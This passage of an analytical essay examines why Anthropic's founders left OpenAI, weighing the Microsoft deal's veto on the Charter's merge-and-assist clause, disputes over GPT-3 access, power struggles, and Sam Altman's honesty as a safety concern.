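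The clause was already weak before the Microsoft deal. OpenAI's leaders would have decided which rivals counted as value-aligned and whether one of them was close enough to AGI. If they hadn't wanted to step aside, they could have said that the conditions weren't met. The veto allowed Microsoft to refuse as well, and Microsoft had a business interest in refusing.

Amodei later said of the provision that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". As a count, this is far too high. The Charter's commitments fill eight paragraphs, and the merge-and-assist clause is in one of them. One could also count the paragraph on minimising conflicts of interest, and perhaps the one against concentrating power unduly, since a large company had gained a say over what OpenAI could do in an emergency. That makes three of the eight, none of them wholly cancelled. The provision did not affect the commitments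 to do safety research, stay at the cutting edge and cooperate with other institutions.

Amodei may have reached "eighty per cent" by weighing the clauses by importance instead of counting them. Most of the Charter is compatible with OpenAI winning the race to AGI, while this clause would have required it to lose on purpose. Someone who expects the greatest danger to come from a rushed race at the end could reasonably value that promise above everything else in the document, and Amodei had put it first on his list. But the veto removed only the best way of keeping the promise, and some worse ways remained. The figure is therefore a poor description of the contract, though it does reflect how angry he was.

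OpenAI kept citing the clause after the deal. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause as "assisting other organizations to advance safety", leaving out the word "merge" used in 2019, and offered it as proof that OpenAI's structure gave it good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer contained the promise to step aside. OpenAI had therefore abandoned the commitment Amodei cared about most, but more than five years after he left.

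### Selling GPT-3

In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 itself, while other customers kept their access through the API. Brockman had described this kind of licence to Kahn as optional. The Amodeis left about three months later, so the licence fits the timing of their departure much better than the 2019 investment does.

Karen Hao, in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), describes Amodei's position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. This helps explain why he wanted to train GPT-3 on as many chips as possible but resented OpenAI's turn to commerce, since selling a model broadly is a form of adoption. Hao also writes that scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback all began as AI safety projects before they brought OpenAI commercial success, and that many people in the safety camp came to feel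 that the company was twisting their work into something they opposed.

Some of the quarrels were about who should have access to GPT-3. During its private test, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and Altman gave him one. According to 龙, Amodei later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Altman also met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and suggested letting him try the model, but Clark prevented it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) gives the West episode as much prominence as the plan to sell AGI, which seems to overstate its importance. Giving a celebrity access was a publicity risk, but the hidden list, if Amodei was right about it, was more serious, because a safety team can't judge how people might misuse a model without knowing who is using it.

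Before he resigned, Amodei asked for the safety team to have a veto over new product launches, 龙 reports. The demand was partly a bargaining move, since he expected Altman to refuse and hoped to force a compromise, but it shows what he was still fighting about in 2020. Reporters also describe demands about whom he would report to and whether he would have to work with Brockman. None of the reported demands would have undone Microsoft's veto on mergers.

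### Was the deal the reason?

Amodei has denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal. He stayed for about 18 months after discovering the veto and accepted a promotion during that time. This is strong evidence against the idea that the safety people left simply because OpenAI took Microsoft's money.

Amodei's 2024 denial deserves some caution. According to 龙, the two sides agreed when they parted not to disparage each other in public, so he may have been tactful. A person can also stay in a job for 18 months after deciding that it can't last. At some point in 2019, Amodei considered leaving OpenAI for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and Jared Kaplan suggested that he start a company with the other safety-minded staff instead. 龙 doesn't say whether this was before or after the Microsoft deal.

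He also had a good reason to stay. Microsoft was providing the computing power for the models he wanted to build, and GPT-3 was his team's project. If he had left in the summer of 2019, he would have given up the largest scaling experiment yet, just after OpenAI had found the money for it. He had as much use for the investment as anyone at OpenAI, so he probably did not object to Microsoft's money as such.

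Amodei objected to one of the terms and to how he learned of it. Hao writes that he saw Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" as immoral behaviour that could put humanity's future at risk, where others might have seen ordinary corporate manoeuvring. By Amodei's account, Altman had agreed to what he had asked for above all else, and the contract then differed from what they had agreed. After that, he would have trusted any new safety promise from Altman less, including promises about GPT-3's customers or the next model's release. The deal could have damaged his trust in June 2019 without leading him to resign until a new dispute in which he would have had to take Altman's word.

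It is less clear that the deal started the distrust. In Roose's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the condition, and Amodei assumed Altman was lying. If Amodei had still trusted him, he would probably have been disappointed but believed such an ordinary explanation.

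## How much was a fight over power and trust?

By the time OpenAI closed the Microsoft deal, Dario Amodei had been quarrelling with its other leaders for about two years, and many of the quarrels had nothing to do with money. Hagey and Jin's March 2026 Journal investigation, in To Vima, has the most detail on them. Most of their sources are unnamed. Several scenes involve only three or four people, so the details must have come from someone in the room or someone they told, and readers can't tell which side that person was on. The account is more reliable where Hagey and Jin quote a document, such as an email to the board.

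### From the group house to the promotion

In early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, he and Karnofsky argued with Brockman in the group house about who should be told about coming advances in AI. Brockman thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted the wisdom of broadcasting the most bullish forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman concluded that they didn't want the public to know. Years later he came to think the exchange showed a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

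That is the closest Brockman has come to explaining the split, and it has some merit. Amodei did later want to build GPT-3 quickly and hold back its release, while OpenAI's leaders wanted people to use it. But telling the government first doesn't mean keeping the public uninformed, and Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken people on what AI may do to society. Amodei also still joined OpenAI a few months after the argument, and Brockman still recruited Amodei's sister, so neither man can have thought it decisive at the time.

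The trouble inside OpenAI began in 2017, when Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between six and twelve of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei watched them go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei and Altman agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the firings. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Amodei soon learned, from a remark Brockman made in a meeting, that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

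All three men have confirmed that this pact existed, according to a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Brockman calls it informal and "purely altruistic", and says Altman offered, over their objections, to step down if they both asked him to. Amodei had wanted to know that Brockman and Sutskever would not have the final say, and Altman had given it to them, though he could technically keep both promises because people who can remove a chief executive are not running the company. Since nobody disputes the pact, this is better evidence than most that Altman told different people what each wanted to hear.

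The next fight looks much more like a turf war. Alec Radford, the researcher whose work led to the GPT models, ran OpenAI's language project with Daniela Amodei. Brockman wanted to join it, and Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out. When Altman lobbied on Brockman's behalf, Daniela offered to step down as head of the project rather than let him in. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified and felt that the executives were using him in a proxy war. Brockman stayed off the project.

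Whoever ran that project would have a large say in how OpenAI built its most powerful models, so there may have been a safety argument for keeping someone careful in charge of it. Hagey and Jin don't report that Amodei made that argument.

Amodei's complaints about credit are harder still to connect to safety. He told people that Altman underplayed his role. It annoyed him that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei got angry when he learned the slide was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

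In 2019 Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research, and Altman agreed. Altman told the board in a November email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Altman probably asked for that promise because he thought Amodei had a habit of disparaging other people's work. The email also suggests that status was important to Amodei, since equal publicity was one of the terms.

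### The plotting accusation

A few months later, Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him. In Hagey and Jin's version, he said they had been encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and that he had heard this from another top executive. The Amodeis denied it. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

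The New Yorker's version, which Mowshowitz also quotes, draws on Dario Amodei's notes and on a person briefed on the exchange. In it, Altman accused the Amodeis of planning a coup, saying he had this on "good authority" from a senior executive. When Altman then denied having made the claim, Daniela answered, "You just said that." Altman told the magazine this was not quite how he remembered it, and he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

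Unflattering feedback is very different from a coup. The board of a nonprofit ought to hear what senior staff think of the chief executive, so what Altman alleged in the Journal's version might not even have been misconduct. His own phrase is closer to that version. In both versions, however, he cites an executive who then contradicts him to his face, and his reply softens the charge without explaining the contradiction. Both versions may also originate with the Amodeis, who had the most reason to tell the story.

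Altman's suspicion had some basis. Colleagues called Dario Amodei's clique "the pandas", after the costume he wore to his sister Daniela's wedding. Daniela's husband had a seat on the board. By 2020 the siblings were building an inner circle with private Slack channels, according to 龙's summary of Roose's report, and Dario was keeping his notes on Altman. None of this proves that they wanted Altman out, but many chief executives would have worried.

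By March 2020, relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes that got her what she wanted. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the fight became so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw it.

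Hagey and Jin give no examples of the processes Brockman had in mind. The processes may have been safety measures, such as requiring sign-off before a model's release, which can seem like bureaucracy to the person waiting for approval. 量子位, also summarising Roose, writes that Daniela clashed with Brockman and Murati several times over safety. But managers also invent procedures to protect their territory, and these may have been of that kind.

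### "Because safety"

Some colleagues had a more general complaint about Dario Amodei. A former co-worker, as summarized by 龙, recalls that Amodei would announce that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that he came to use safety as a shortcut to winning any argument. This infuriated people on other teams, because anyone who disagreed with him seemed not to care about safety. 量子位 adds that OpenAI's managers came to suspect him of using safety to take over decisions. Amodei thought they would overrule any safety measure that got in the way of business. Some people at OpenAI still describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and good at disguising that hunger in moral language.

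These critics are now rivals of Anthropic, and calling someone power-hungry is an easy way to avoid answering their argument. But the complaint about his manner is specific and doesn't depend on his motives. A person can be right about the danger and still use it to shut down a discussion about something else.

A person who spoke to Amodei at the time gave Roose a different picture of his temper. The paraphrased account was that there was a new crisis every day, and that Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours unless Amodei threw a fit. If Amodei thought only his outbursts restrained the company, he would have taken complaints about his behaviour as proof that the outbursts were working, while his colleagues would have seen a man who lost his temper until he got what he wanted.

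### The terms for staying

Late in 2020, as the group around Amodei prepared to leave, Altman went to his house and asked him to stay. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei said he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Roose also reports a demand for a safety-team veto over product launches.

Sutskever has described harsher terms. In 2023, while trying to get the board to remove Altman, he wrote a 52-page memo for its independent directors. One example in a section called "Pitting People Against Each Other" was Amodei against Brockman and Sutskever himself. Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had not taken a firm position. In a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he had been faulting Altman for neither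 accepting nor rejecting the conditions. His overall sense was that they were "not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

This testimony has several weaknesses. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, so a demand to run all research was partly a demand for his job. He said he lacked "precise enough knowledge" of the conditions, and he didn't say when Amodei had set them, so Amodei may not have set them in late 2020. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and that interest had grown since he left. He also thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

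Still, the accounts are closer than they look. Someone who stays at a company but can't work with its chairman is in effect asking the chief executive to choose between them, and Sutskever may have described that choice more bluntly. The accounts differ more over what Amodei wanted for himself. Running all of research would clearly have given him more power. Reporting to the board instead of Altman would also have raised his rank, but he would still have answered to the nonprofit's directors, whose job was to protect the mission. Companies often have their internal auditors report to the board for the same reason, so that the people they audit can't bury the findings.

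Even this milder demand would have looked self-interested to Altman. The board had included Amodei's brother-in-law, and the launch veto would have gone to a team that Amodei led. If Amodei had asked for an independent safety committee without a seat for himself, his critics would have had a much weaker case.

Sutskever's complaint about Altman also suggests a less sinister explanation for some of the deceptions. Altman may have let each side believe it was winning because he hated confrontation. That would explain both the promises of 2018 and the failure to answer Amodei's demands, though it wouldn't have made his word any more reliable.

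### Altman on the stand

The Musk v. Altman trial in the spring of 2026 was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission, but it turned into an argument about Altman's honesty. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Parameter reports that Altman then changed his answer to yes, and that Molo confronted him with accusations from former associates, including Amodei. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that.

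Ortutay and O'Brien report that Altman also said he had resisted Musk's attempts to control OpenAI because he and his co-founders did not want one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. A chief executive who believed this could have turned down Amodei's terms for the same reason, though that belief is also a good argument for strong checks on Altman.

The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but it was deciding Musk's claims, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman misled the Amodeis. The investigation that followed his brief removal as chief executive in 2023 doesn't show this either. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* says the investigation cleared him of being manipulative and dishonest. But Mowshowitz, drawing on The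 New Yorker, says it looked only at narrow claims of possible criminality and never produced a written report.

### Is a leader's honesty a safety matter?

The Decoder accepts that plenty of evidence supports the safety explanation, but concludes from the Journal's investigation that the breakup "ran deeper than ideology" and involved slights and power struggles. Even if the founders left because they couldn't stand Altman and Brockman, safety could still have been a reason, because people can distrust someone for reasons that bear directly on safety.

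The argument is roughly that a safety team relies on what the chief executive tells it about who is using a model, which checks it has passed and what the company has promised its investors. If he says different things to different people, the team can't do its job, however good its research is. At most companies, the damage from a dishonest boss is limited, and courts or competitors eventually repair some of it. Someone who thinks AGI could cause an irreversible catastrophe will not want to rely on such repairs, and will hold the person in charge of AGI to a higher standard than the head of a payments company.

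Amodei had reached this view while he was still at OpenAI. He wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to a New Yorker article quoted by Mowshowitz. In 2019 he also warned colleagues by email that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it, according to 量子位. So he was thinking about safety in the same period that he was fighting over titles.

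Sutskever made the same connection, although he had been on the other side of the fight over Amodei's terms. He later wrote that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Before the board removed Altman in 2023, Sutskever told three of its members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Sutskever had no reason to help Amodei, but he did want Altman gone. He afterwards backed Altman's return, saying he wanted to save the company from destruction.

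The clearest example comes from Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer after the Amodeis left. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. If she is right, a false statement could have put a model into use without its safety review, which is the danger the argument describes. Sutskever's memo covers what seems to be the same episode, but he testified that he heard about it from Murati and never checked with the lawyer concerned, so his account doesn't independently confirm hers. Murati also now runs a rival AI company. The episode happened years after the Amodeis resigned, so it can support their judgment of Altman but can't have been a reason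 for it.

Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the Anthropic founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and the other executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. But in 2015 Altman had written on his blog that a superhuman machine could wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal, so on paper he had been as worried as Amodei. Either Altman had since changed his mind, or Amodei no longer believed that he meant it, in which case even the disagreement about risk was about trust.

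This argument can justify almost anything. If it matters so much who controls AGI, then every fight about a reporting line or a seat in a meeting is also about the fate of humanity, and whoever makes the argument always concludes that they are the safer choice. Musk used something like it too. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when they weren't obvious to others, as Ortutay and O'Brien report. In his deposition, Sutskever sounded weary of the contest. He expected that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will be very good at power, and said that picking that person would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

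People can abuse the argument, which doesn't make it wrong but does mean it needs a limit. A reasonable limit is to count only deception about something safety work depends on. By that standard, Amodei had two strong complaints, about Microsoft's veto and the longer list of GPT-3 customers, if his account of them is right. The 2018 pact also counts to some extent, because it concerned who could remove the head of the lab. The Obama meeting, the podcast and the publicity terms don't count. Keeping Brockman off the language project doesn't either, at least for the reasons Hagey and Jin report. The plotting accusation falls in between, because it gave the Amodeis a reason to doubt Altman's word but was about office politics.

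We can't tell from the founders' departure which complaints mattered most, because starting their own company let them both run a lab on their own ideas about safety and have leaders they trusted, since they led it themselves. They later had one chance to gain power over OpenAI itself. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the board fired Altman in November 2023, there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which company had approached the other. The Information notes that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge.

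The merger talks must have looked like proof to people at OpenAI who thought the Amodeis wanted power. But Dario Amodei had also fought to keep a merger between labs possible in 2019, when he had no company of his own to merge. Sutskever remembered both Amodeis being on the call, where Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once, which is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that the Amodeis would do anything to control OpenAI.
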